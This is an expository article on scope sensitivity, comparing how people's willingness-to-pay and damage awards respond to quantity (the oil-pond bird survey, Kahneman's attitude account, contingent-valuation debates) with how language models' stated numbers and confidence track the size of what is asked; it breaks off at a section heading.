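# Do language models' numerical estimates track the size of what is asked, or express an attitude?

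## What a number in an answer can express

Scope sensitivity is how much an answer changes when only the size, or scope, of the thing asked about changes. Psychologists and economists measure it to find out whether the prices and ratings people give depend on the size of a problem or express how strongly they feel about it. The same question arises for large language models because people act on the forecasts, prices, ratings and estimates these models give.

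Much of the debate about people goes back to a survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). The researchers told visitors to two shopping malls that migrating waterfowl die every year in ponds of waste oil, and that a proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Each visitor named the most their household would agree to pay per year, through higher prices, for the covers. Each saw one of three versions of the questionnaire, which said the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year and were otherwise identical. This is a quantity design, a test in which separate groups get the same question with different amounts.

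The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups.

Scope elasticity puts such a result into one figure. It is the percentage change in an answer per one per cent change in scope, and for two amounts q₁ and q₂ with answers v₁ and v₂ the formula is

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\ln(v_2/v_1)}{\ln(q_2/q_1)} = \frac{\ln(88/80)}{\ln(200{,}000/2{,}000)} = \frac{0.095}{4.605} \approx 0.02$$

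An elasticity of 1 means the answer grows in proportion to the scope, and 0 means it does not grow. At an elasticity of 0.02, a hundredfold increase in birds raises the average offer by a tenth.

The answers varied widely within each group (standard deviations ran from $132 to $187, with about 285 people per group), so the elasticity of 0.02 is uncertain. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.10. One of the models that Desvousges and colleagues fitted, a logarithmic one, predicted averages of $81, $80 and $123. That rise was significant only at the 10 per cent level and amounts to an elasticity of just 0.09. The number of birds may have made a difference, but a very small one.

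The survey's wording and funding both affect how much weight its result can carry. The questionnaire also expressed the deaths as shares of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent"), so a respondent who relied on the shares and ignored the counts saw three descriptions of a small fraction. Exxon paid for the work after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when the damages it owed might have depended on contingent valuation, the method of asking people what they would pay for something not sold in any market. A poor result for the method suited Exxon, though Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass. Economists still argue over what such tests prove.

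### From a feeling to a figure

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) explained the flat answers by how respondents arrive at a dollar figure. A respondent first imagines a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers that cannot get out of the pond, and this image evokes a feeling of a certain strength. The image doesn't include the number of birds, so the number has little or no influence on the feeling unless something draws attention to it. The respondent then expresses the feeling on the scale the question supplies, here dollars per year.

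Kahneman and colleagues call the first part of this process "valuation by prototype" and use "extension neglect" for the disregard of the set's size. They borrow the word "attitude" from social psychology, where it means a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. A dollar answer produced this way is an attitude expression, which shows how strongly someone favours or fears a thing in whatever units the questioner chose.

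They extend the account to probabilities. In a well-known experiment, people read a description of a woman, Linda, that fits the stereotype of a feminist but not of a bank teller. Participants rated "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On this account, they judged how well Linda resembled a type and reported that resemblance as a probability.

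The account has a formula:

$$X = A + S + e$$

X is the answer on some scale. A is the valuation shared by every expression of the same attitude, whether the person answers in dollars, in points or with a vote. S is the part of the answer specific to one kind of response, and e is error.

In support of A, Kahneman and colleagues cite judgments of 37 public issues, most of them environmental, by separate groups of people using four scales. The ranking by average willingness to pay correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the rankings by importance, political support and expected satisfaction from contributing. Those correlations were not much lower than the reliability of the scales. This support is weaker than it looks, because the rankings would agree just as well if people valued each issue correctly and every scale measured that value. The agreement shows a common factor, but only the insensitivity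 to scope suggests that this factor is a feeling about a typical case.

S is easiest to see in their work on punitive damages, the extra sums that American juries award to punish a defendant. People read about companies whose products had injured someone. The severity of the injury did not affect how outrageous they found a company's conduct, but it did affect how harshly they wanted to punish the company and how much they awarded. Of these three responses, the company's size affected only the sum awarded, presumably because a payment that would cripple a small firm is trivial for a large one. So a number can respond strongly to a quantity through S alone, by way of the scale, while the underlying valuation stays the same.

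Under this account, answers can still vary with the quantity. When the quantity is conspicuous and easy to recognise as high or low, people use it, but they add it as one more consideration. In one experiment, the questions varied both the species in trouble and how far its population had fallen. A steeper fall raised the answer by nearly the same amount for an unappealing species as for a popular one. If the answers had represented the value of the animals multiplied by the number lost, the steeper fall should have added more for the popular species. An answer that rises with the quantity can therefore still express an attitude, and the rise alone does not show that the respondent weighed the amount properly.

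### How a language model arrives at a figure

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software either takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model writes numbers in the same way. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that in the phrase "the confidence is 95%", the 9 and the 5 each come from a probability distribution over alternatives that the finished text no longer shows.

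Their study gives an idea of how much goes missing. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated its confidence in each of its answers on a standard set of sentences to classify by sentiment. It used only eight different values for the whole set, and more than half of them were exactly 95 per cent. Merdjanovska and colleagues then computed a weighted figure, in which every possible digit counts in proportion to its probability:

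$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model gives a 9 in the tens place a probability of 60 per cent and an 8 a probability of 40 per cent, and gives a 5 in the units place a probability of 100 per cent. It will most likely write 95, but the weighted figure is 54 + 32 + 5 = 91. On the same set of sentences, this calculation raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630. Coarse written answers are a problem for a test of scope because two questions of different size can both receive a "95" even when the digit probabilities differ.

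Many models write out their reasoning before giving a number. That reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model generates the number, so if the model writes that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000, its estimate can change. A model that must answer immediately has no written reasoning to use.

A probability that the model writes out is a verbalized probability. It can be far from the token probability, which is the probability that the model assigns to the answer itself as a continuation of the text. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models predict how particular national groups answer questions from the World Values Survey. They compared the percentages that a model wrote for the options with the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. On 37 per cent of the questions, averaged over the models, the two methods gave different options as the most likely.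 *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of several models, found a similar gap in confidence. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence read from token probabilities on the same items.

An answer's token probability can change with the text before it, which is a good reason not to treat any one reading as the model's real belief and the written number as only a comment on it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

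Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue more broadly, in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, that stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. All three are affiliated with a company that builds the kind of system they recommend instead. Stated confidence is generated text, but their conclusion does not follow, because generated text can still depend on an internal estimate. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found such an estimate in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A signal of confidence forms just after the answer, and the model retrieves it later when it states a number or a confidence class. When the researchers copied this signal from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the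 stated confidence fell. The signal also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. Most of these experiments suppressed written reasoning, and they concern confidence in answers to factual questions, so they do not show whether a model forms a comparable estimate of what 200,000 birds are worth.

### Four processes behind an answer

At least four different things may explain whether a model's number changes when the amount in the question changes.

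The model may not take the size of the quantity into account. Something inside it always differs between "2,000" and "200,000" because the digits in the prompt differ, but there may be no part of the computation that treats one as larger than the other and affects the answer.

The number may reflect the quantity but compress it, so that large differences in scope become small differences in the number. It may only rank cases by intensity, so that readers can tell which of two cases is worse but not how much worse. Or it may track the quantity, so that it changes by as much as it should when the quantity changes.

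Invented figures show how the four come apart. Imagine a model that sees three amounts side by side and answers 80 for the smallest.

| Process | Answers for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 | Answers for 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not register the quantity | 80, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Compresses it (elasticity 0.2) | 80, 127, 201 | 80, 87, 92 |
| Only ranks the cases | 80, 100, 120 | 80, 100, 120 |
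| Tracks it, where proportion is correct | 80, 800, 8,000 | 80, 120, 160 |

With the widely spaced amounts alone, compression and ranking are hard to tell apart because both give a modest rise. The closely spaced amounts distinguish them, since a ranking stays the same as long as the order does. Few experiments on models compare the two spacings.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) report a clear case of compression. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They then fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power, the scope elasticity. When each sum came in its own prompt, the elasticity lay between 0.01 and 0.37 across nine models. Two of the models also rated all the sums together in a single prompt, and their elasticity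 rose from roughly 0.2 or less to between 0.87 and 0.98. Their ratings were then nearly proportional to the sums, so these two models could tell the sums apart by size.

The nearly straight line isn't necessarily the model's true valuation, because showing a list of sums next to a bounded scale encourages the model to spread the sums across the scale. The categories are also hard to tell apart at the bottom of the range. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had a power of 0.03 or less in separate prompts, and nobody could tell from the answers alone whether it had registered the sum at all.

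People, too, can rank things without a reliable scale. In the punitive-damages research, differences between the cases accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in raw dollar awards, but 51 per cent after Kahneman and colleagues replaced each person's awards with their rank order. The participants agreed fairly well on which companies deserved more punishment, but hardly at all on how many dollars a given degree of punishment called for. Kahneman and colleagues trace this to the lack of a modulus, a reference number that fixes a scale's units. If everyone had first learned that a certain case was worth $1 million, they could have placed the others relative to it. Without a modulus, each person picks a starting level more or less arbitrarily.

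For people, A in the formula is an emotional response. For a language model, "attitude" describes only a pattern in the answers, which agree across scales, follow the general character of a case and respond weakly to its size. A model can show that pattern without feeling anything, by reproducing the way people write about dying birds. Marks and Vollberg asked explicitly about feelings, and they say the ratings are not evidence that models feel.

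### How much an answer ought to move

A low scope elasticity is an error only if the correct answer changes more with scope than the model's answer does, which depends on the kind of number requested.

For physical quantities, the facts determine what the elasticity should be. If every pond needs one net, a hundred times as many ponds need a hundred times as many nets, so the elasticity should be 1. But doubling the diameter of a round pond quadruples the area its net has to cover, so in that case the elasticity should be 2.

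Probability theory limits what forecasts can be correct. An event cannot be less likely to happen within five years than within one, and a flood cannot be more likely to pass four metres than three. How far a forecast should rise with the length of the period depends on the case. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance each year, independently of other years. Its chance over five years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.88. With a 50 per cent chance each year, the five-year figure is 97 per cent and the elasticity is only 0.41, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Both forecasts are correct under these assumptions. If the risk may vary from year to year, probability theory requires only that the five-year figure be no lower than the one-year figure. Calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match the frequency of events, is a separate matter.

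A price need not rise in proportion to the amount of the good. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies economists' survey tests to the advice of language models, takes three looser predictions from economic theory: support for a programme should weaken as its price rises, a larger amount of the good should be worth more, and the payer's income should make a difference. Households have limited incomes, and people may care less about each further bird once many are safe. Desvousges and colleagues therefore tested only whether offers rose with the number of birds, a much weaker requirement than an elasticity of 1, and found that they did not. Kahneman and colleagues think limited income is an implausible explanation for such flat answers because the sums are so small. But an elasticity of, say, 0.3 is harder to interpret. It may come from compression or from a sensible judgement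 that additional units are worth less, and the elasticity alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Ratings have no fixed unit. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, people call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the car with other cars. Measurements in metres would show that the car is larger. "Very serious" on a seven-point scale is relative in the same way as "big", so a model's rating of 6 for an oil spill may be relative to other oil spills. The scale also stops at 7, so a harm a hundred times worse than one rated 6 can score at most one point higher.

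The elasticity of a rating depends on how the questioner labels the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 5 to 6 is an increase of 20 per cent. If the same seven points are labelled 0 to 6, the same move is from 4 to 5, an increase of 25 per cent. One can still reasonably require ratings to be in the correct order, so when two harms differ only in size and the model sees both, the larger should not get the milder rating.

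## The tests used on people

A low scope elasticity has several possible explanations, so psychologists and economists built a range of tests, some of which do not depend on how steeply answers rise with the size of what is asked. They mostly applied these tests to the dollar amounts that people would pay for a cleaner environment and that jurors would make a company pay in punitive damages.

### Changing the amount

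The flat answers about oil ponds came from a questionnaire that shoppers filled in at a mall. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, put far more effort into explaining the quantity. They studied trihalomethanes, chemicals that chlorine leaves in drinking water and that slightly raise the risk of cancer decades later. Interviewers spoke to 237 people in Herrin, a small town in Illinois, for about half an hour each. They showed a ladder of risks, with the bottom magnified to make very small risks easier to see, and converted each risk into cigarettes smoked over a lifetime. Respondents then stated the largest increase in their yearly water bill that they would accept for each of three filtering programmes. They were randomly assigned to see either three small reductions in risk or three larger ones.

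| | Smallest programme | Middle programme | Largest programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with small reductions | 0.04 deaths: $3.78 | 0.43 deaths: $11.37 | 1.33 deaths: $23.73 |
| Group with large reductions | 2.43 deaths: $15.23 | 4.43 deaths: $26.25 | 8.93 deaths: $44.27 |

The deaths are those that the programme would prevent each year per 100,000 people, and the dollar figures are average payments.

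Kahneman and colleagues cite the $3.78 and the $15.23 as a fourfold rise in payment for a 600-fold rise in risk, which would be an elasticity of 0.22. The 600 seems to be a mistake, because Carson and Mitchell's own figures are 0.04 and 2.43 deaths per 100,000, a factor of 61, which makes the elasticity 0.34. The middle and largest programmes of the two groups give almost the same elasticity, 0.36 and 0.33.

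Within each group the answers rose faster, with an elasticity from the smallest to the largest programme of 0.52 in one group and 0.82 in the other. People would pay $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33 deaths when it was the largest on offer, but only $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43 deaths when it was the smallest. This pattern would arise if respondents partly ranked the three programmes and spread their payments accordingly. Carson and Mitchell prefer another explanation, that residents overstated or understated some values to push the town towards the programme they wanted. Their fitted model is consistent with either explanation: being the largest of the three raised a payment by about 43 per cent, and being the smallest cut it by about 30 per cent.

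Economic theory predicts that payments for very small reductions in risk should be nearly proportional to the reduction, as long as the payments are small compared with income. Carson and Mitchell acknowledge this, but payments in their study rose more slowly. They report that dividing the fitted payments by the deaths prevented gives about $3.5 million per life for the smallest programme and $113,000 for the largest. They attribute the difference to the declining value of further safety, but it is hard to see why preventing a death from the same cause in the same town should be worth 31 times as much when the filter prevents fewer deaths.

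The elasticity of 0.34 is uncertain because 87 per cent of the first group offered nothing for the smallest programme, so the $3.78 average comes from a few people. When Carson and Mitchell dropped the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers, that average fell to $1.13, which raises the elasticity to 0.59. Both estimates show that respondents took some account of the amount.

Other studies that varied quantity found weaker responses. Kahneman and colleagues cite a British survey in which Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips tripled the number of road injuries that a safety programme would prevent. The amount respondents were willing to pay rose by 29 per cent, an elasticity of 0.23. In an experiment by Baron and Greene, a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect.

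### Parts and wholes

Researchers can also change what a good includes. They may describe two species to one group and four to another. In a procedure called embedding, they may instead ask what people would pay for all marine mammals and then how much of that sum should go to dolphins.

The economist Peter Diamond proposed an adding-up test for such answers. Apart from the effect of having less money left after paying for the first part, they should satisfy

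$$\text{WTP}(A \text{ and } B) = \text{WTP}(A) + \text{WTP}(B \mid A \text{ already provided})$$

where WTP is willingness to pay. The condition in the last term allows for substitution. If a clean lake A makes people care less about lake B, they may pay less for B once they have A, and the sum still holds. Attitude expressions would usually fail. Suppose the thought of a polluted lake is worth about $50 to people however many lakes are involved. They will then offer $50 for A, $50 for both, and perhaps $40 for B when told that A is already clean, so the parts come to $90 and the whole to $50.

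Kemp and Maxwell report the most dramatic result, from a study of embedding. People would pay an average of $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it on its own, but $0.29 when they first stated a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it among narrower and narrower causes. Kahneman and colleagues count this as a plain violation of adding up. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replies that Kemp and Maxwell tested the order of the questions, not scope. Economic theory predicts that the last item on the list will get less, because a household that has just paid for many other programmes has less money and may feel less need for one more. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, complain that the word "embedding" covers both effects that theory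 predicts and effects it does not.

They are right that both accounts predict a fall, but this fall was by a factor of nearly 300. An $85 payment is too small to strain most budgets, so for theory to explain a fall that large, the other programmes would have to replace almost everything people valued about the Alaskan coast. That is hard to believe, although the theory sets no limit on how far one good can substitute for another.

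An earlier telephone survey by Kahneman and Knetsch, which Carson reprints, lets us examine order and scope separately. One group said how much they would pay for environmental services, then how much of that would go to improving disaster preparedness, and then how much of the preparedness money would go to rescue equipment and staff. A second group began with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about rescue.

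| | Began with environmental services | Began with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

The bottom row shows that people offer less for rescue the later they are asked about it, which theory allows. The opening answers, $135.91, $151.60 and $122.64, test scope, and they barely differ although each good is supposed to contain the next. Carson objects that nobody who hears "environmental services" thinks of disaster preparedness, which is a fair point about the first pair. For the second pair, Carson sees the expected order, and the medians ($50 and $25) support this better than the averages do. The survey had fewer than 80 people per group, so it is poor evidence for either side.

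Tests that use lists of different goods can also be hard to interpret. Carson and several colleagues asked about the harm that the pesticide DDT had done to wildlife near Los Angeles. People offered more to restore two fish species (the white croaker and the kelp bass) and two bird species (the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon) than to restore the fish alone, and the researchers concluded that payments respond to scope. But Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people value a mixed list by its most valuable item. If so, replacing the fish with eagles would have raised the payment as much as adding eagles did. A third group asked about the birds alone would have helped to settle this. If people judge by the best item, that group should offer about as much as the group asked about all four species.

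### The same cases on different scales

The high correlations between payments and ratings over 37 public issues come from *Determinants of stated willingness to pay for public goods* (Kahneman and Ritov, 1994). The researchers gave 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum brief headlines, each with a one-sentence proposal. One headline was about pollution threatening the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used only one scale, so nobody could make the payments agree with the ratings by remembering an earlier answer.

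Kahneman, Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein did the same with 28 invented cases in which a company's product had injured someone. Each of 899 people eligible for jury service read ten cases and judged all ten on a single scale. The ranking of the cases by median dollar award correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and at 0.92 with the ranking by how severely people wanted to punish the company.

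Such correlations fit either account. But if importance ratings, which have no units, give nearly the same order as dollar answers, the dollar answers add little information about relative value.

The correlations used to defend contingent valuation are just as inconclusive. Carson and colleagues collected 616 cases in which the value of roughly the same good had been estimated both from a survey and from behaviour, such as what people spend to travel to a lake. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.98. But a set that includes both cheap and expensive goods will produce a high correlation even if people barely respond to the amount of any particular good. Testing scope with correlations requires items that differ only in amount, and neither collection was built that way.

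*Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a related study of 16 threats to health or the environment, varied whether a harm had a human or natural cause without changing the amount of damage. People offered somewhat more to prevent or repair the harm when the cause was human. This fits the idea that blame affects the answer, although people may also have good reasons to care who caused the damage.

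### Adding or multiplying

In the species-decline study, Kahneman and Ritov tested whether people multiply the value of an animal by the size of the loss or add the two. The test does not need a correct price for any species. Suppose each percentage point of decline is worth $0.30 for a popular species and $0.10 for an unpopular one. If the decline goes from 20 to 60 per cent, a respondent who multiplies raises the offer by $12 for the popular species (from $6 to $18) and by $4 for the unpopular one (from $2 to $6). A respondent who treats the decline as one more reason for concern might raise both offers by $5.

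Respondents read messages about a species in decline, such as a 50 per cent fall in the number of dolphins in a coastal preserve. The species and the size of the decline varied between messages. Some respondents rated the importance of the problem. Others had $40 to give to a general environmental fund and decided how much of it to redirect to the species. The effects of the species and the size of the decline were almost perfectly additive on both measures.

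There is one way in which proper multiplication could look like this. If value is the product of the worth w of each animal and the number q, and a respondent's scale squeezes large values logarithmically, the answers follow

$$\ln(w \times q) = \ln w + \ln q$$

and a larger q adds the same amount for every species. Ratings from 0 to 6 might well behave in this manner. Dollars are less likely to, since people usually compress unbounded scales by a power, and a power of a product is still a product. The $40 limit weakens this defence of the dollar result, because it turned the dollars into a bounded scale as well.

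Similar results in quite different settings make the additive reading more convincing. People who judge painful medical procedures seem to reason that a procedure was very painful but at least short, treating duration as a separate consideration. Sometimes people get even the direction of duration's effect wrong. In one experiment, researchers extended an unpleasant experience with a period of milder discomfort, and people remembered the longer experience as less bad, even though it involved more total discomfort.

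### One at a time or side by side

If people hold a definite value for each item, they should give the same values whether they judge the items separately or together. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein tested this with two lawsuits. In one, a faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, and the company already had to pay $500,000 in compensation. In the other, a business fraud had led to $10 million in compensation. The 114 participants, all eligible for jury service, set punitive damages for one case or both.

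People who saw only one case awarded a median of $2 million for a child's injury and $5 million for a fraud. People who saw both awarded $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud, and 75 per cent of them gave more to the injured child. A fraud judged on its own seems bad compared with other frauds, but it seems less serious next to a child's injury because it involves only money.

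Kahneman and colleagues infer that the comparison changed people's feelings, not just how they expressed them. They argue that a dollar, unlike a rating, means the same whichever cases are judged together. This inference is hard to reconcile with their own claim that dollar awards have no modulus. If jurors choose a unit more or less arbitrarily, the $10 million of compensation may have suggested a larger unit to those who saw only the fraud, and Kahneman and colleagues themselves think it pulled awards upwards. Feelings about the fraud need not have changed. They mention later data in which ratings of outrage also shifted, but ratings are relative, as they say. The reversal does establish that neither pair of awards can be read as a fixed price for wrongdoing.

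Payments for public goods shift in the same way, though less. Residents of Austin, Texas, offered $45 for coral reefs or $69 for treating a bone-marrow cancer in old people when that was the first problem they considered. They offered $59 for the reefs and $109 for the cancer treatment when they had already considered the other problem. The gap roughly doubled, but the cancer treatment received the higher offer both times. Kahneman and Ritov found a larger effect when they asked people to choose between two problems instead of pricing them. In seven pairs of an environmental problem and a health problem, 66 per cent of the choices favoured health, but only 41 per cent of the people who stated different payments for the two offered more for health. Choices and payments agreed in five pairs where both problems came from the same category, which suggests that the contrast between categories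 caused the reversals.

Few people can tell whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot, but anyone can see that 200,000 is more when both numbers are on the page. Under either account, then, people who see several amounts may respond to the differences between them. Kahneman and colleagues discount such responses because a person can produce them knowing only that more should cost more.

Carson gives a good counterexample from a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which the same people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third hardly at all. The third rise would have toppled many of the limestone towers the lake is famous for. These respondents were not applying a rule that more water is better. But they were responding to a change in how the lake would look, and such a change can alter an attitude as easily as an economic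 value.

### Dollars without a common unit

Most rating scales have a top, and dollars do not. Psychologists know from experiments on loudness and brightness that people who rate things on an unbounded scale without a modulus still roughly agree about ratios. If m is the starting level that a person picks, A the strength of the thing itself and e an error, the answer is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

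$$x = m \times A \times e \qquad\qquad \ln x = \ln m + \ln A + \ln e$$

The product implies that the answers will be skewed, with a few enormous ones, and that people who give higher numbers on average will also give more widely spread ones. The dollar answers showed both patterns. The correlation between a person's average and the spread of their answers was 0.93 for payments towards public issues and 0.90 for punitive awards.

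Taking logarithms keeps people who start from very large amounts from dominating the results. In the 28 injury cases, differences between the cases explained 6 per cent of the variation in the raw awards and 42 per cent after taking logarithms, nearly as much as when the awards were ranked. For the 37 public issues, the share rose only from 4 to 8 per cent, so the idea that people share an attitude but express it in noisy dollar amounts fits jurors much better than donors. The noise is still a serious practical problem for juries. When Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein simulated juries of twelve, the correlation between two juries' rankings of the cases by award was only 0.42.

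These statistics cast doubt on the absolute level of a dollar answer, but they are little evidence about whether answers track the size of what is asked. Guesses at physical quantities that have a correct value, such as the height of the tallest redwood, are skewed in much the same way. Giving everyone a modulus, a shared reference case with a value already assigned, would be more informative. Arbitrary differences in level should then mostly disappear, leaving those that come from income or real concern.

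Kahneman and colleagues say existing surveys usually show little or no relation between how much people generally offer to pay and their income or involvement in environmental issues. Carson cites many surveys in which richer people and committed environmentalists offered more. In Herrin, income strongly predicted the size of the offer among those who offered anything. Some of the variation in how much people offer is evidently meaningful, but nobody in this dispute has measured what share.

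### The economists' case

Defenders of contingent valuation accept that people surveyed sometimes offer about the same amount whatever the size of the good, but they deny that this is inevitable. Carson lists more than 30 surveys in which separate groups offered significantly different amounts for different versions of a good, compared with only a handful in which they did not. Carson blames the failures mainly on small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews by telephone or in malls.

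People can reason sensibly and still give answers that don't vary with the size of what is asked, because they are sometimes valuing something other than what the researcher had in mind. In a survey by Ready, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they did not believe a plan could save every farm. Suppose, too, that a researcher offers to buy a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species in it. A sensible respondent will reason that the purchase protects all five and pay as much as someone who was told about all five.

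The strongest evidence on this side is an experiment by Corso, Hammitt and Graham, described by Carson and Mitchell, that compared three visual aids for showing people a reduction in risk. With one aid, payments hardly responded to the size of the reduction. With another they responded somewhat, and with the third they rose almost in proportion. If a better visual aid can make payments respond to the size of the reduction, insensitivity to scope cannot be a fixed property of how people value things.

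Economists explain real but weak responses by limited incomes and substitution between similar goods. They also dispute the adding-up test. Carson reports that Michael Hanemann and others pointed out an assumption in Diamond's application of it to the oil ponds, that people place the same value on stopping oil from killing a number of birds as on adding that many birds to the population. Someone who objects to the oil would value the two differently, and for that person the number of birds may not be the right measure of scope. The two consistency tests examined in *Do Contingent Valuation Estimations Pass a 'Scope' Test?* were also very sensitive to the assumptions needed to predict a precise response.

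### What the psychologists answer

Besides dismissing limited income as an explanation, Kahneman and colleagues reject substitution. They cite several studies in which reminding people of other lakes or other species hardly changed the answers. They add that if the public really were satisfied once a few of Ontario's lakes were clean, this would be wonderful news for polluters. (They describe people in Toronto as willing to pay only a little more for all of the province's lakes than for those in one region. Carson read the difference off the original graph and got 50 per cent.)

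Their main reply is that a statistically significant response can still be inadequate, and Carson's own reanalysis supports this. Schkade and Payne had repeated the oil-pond survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The average answers were $84, $62 and $122 for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds. Carson found that the averages become $38, $45 and $61 without the six largest answers, and that a regression on the logarithm of the payments shows a significant rise. The survey is therefore now listed among those that pass, but a rise from $38 to $61 over a hundredfold increase in the number of birds is an elasticity of only 0.10.

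Kahneman and colleagues call inadequate sensitivity to amount inevitable and dismiss improved surveys as naive. Both claims are too strong, because the experiment with three visual aids is hard to reconcile with them. Their weaker claim, that payments seldom rise as much as one would expect from the amounts, is better supported.

### How much is enough

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. The panel listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey unreliable, and economists have argued ever since about what counts as inadequate. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) quotes the panel's phrase with the emphasis on "inadequate".

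Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for surveys they could use to judge the size of the response and found three. They considered the response too small in all three, including a survey by Chapman and colleagues that had passed the ordinary significance test. Chapman and colleagues replied that the criticism was based on a misreading of their survey.

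Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposes judging the response by its scope elasticity instead of by the adding-up test. In an earlier version, Whitehead argued that the adding-up test makes respondents imagine they already have part of the good and makes surveys more expensive. Whitehead expects elasticities between 0 and 1. This standard is very lenient, because an elasticity of 0.02 is within the range and so the oil-pond survey would pass.

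A review by Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, tried to be stricter. It covers goods that people value without using them, such as a remote species. It sorts surveys that used separate groups into those that pass the scope test, those that fail and those with mixed results, and it considers elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, sees no objective basis for either number. Whitehead also objects that most of the mixed surveys passed under some conditions, and that the reviewers failed one survey whose abstract reports a pass. The number of passes therefore depends on who grades the surveys. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, BP paid for the book in which the 2017 review appeared, and Whitehead had worked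 for the state of Florida in its case against BP.

More recent work suggests that an average elasticity may not describe any individual respondent. Whitehead reports an analysis by Leamer and Lustig in which only about a quarter of respondents paid full attention to both the costs and the benefits they were shown. If a quarter of a sample responded in exact proportion to scope, the rest ignored it, and everyone started from the same payment, a tenfold increase in scope would multiply the average payment by 3.25, an elasticity of 0.51. Researchers would have to look at individual answers to distinguish this mixture from a sample in which everyone shows moderate compression.

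Economists have not settled the dispute. Jerry Hausman concluded in a later critique, which the OECD summarises, that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", and other economists have published detailed replies.

### What each test predicts

Real preferences can blur the predictions below, particularly when further units are worth less or one good replaces another.

| Test | If the answer tracks scope | If the answer expresses an attitude |
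|---|---|---|
| Quantity design | The answer rises as far as the facts or a stable preference require, which is nearly in proportion for small risks. | The answer is flat, or rises a little when the amount is easy to recognise as high or low. |
| Adding-up test | The whole equals one part plus the other part given the first. | The whole is worth little more than its best part, so the parts sum to too much. |
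| Agreement between response scales | Scales rank different issues alike, and also separate cases that differ only in amount. | Scales rank different issues alike, but hardly separate cases that differ only in amount. |
| Size and typical instance | They multiply: extra units count for more when each unit is worth more. | They add: extra units count for the same whatever each is worth. |
| Separate and joint evaluation | Values and their order stay the same. | Values shift and may reverse, and the amount counts for more side by side. |
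| Unbounded scale without a modulus | Levels differ between people for reasons such as income, and a shared reference case changes little. | Levels differ arbitrarily, logarithms or ranks reveal more agreement, and a shared reference case brings levels together. |

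## How models encode quantity and place it on a rating scale

Psychologists who test people see only the question and the answer. With an open language model, researchers can also read the numbers the model computes in between and check whether the amount in the question is still encoded in them when the model starts its answer.

The models in these studies have 26 to 40 layers, each of which computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. If a model represents 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 as amounts, the activations for 20,000 should fall somewhere between those for the other two.

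### Numbers on a compressed scale

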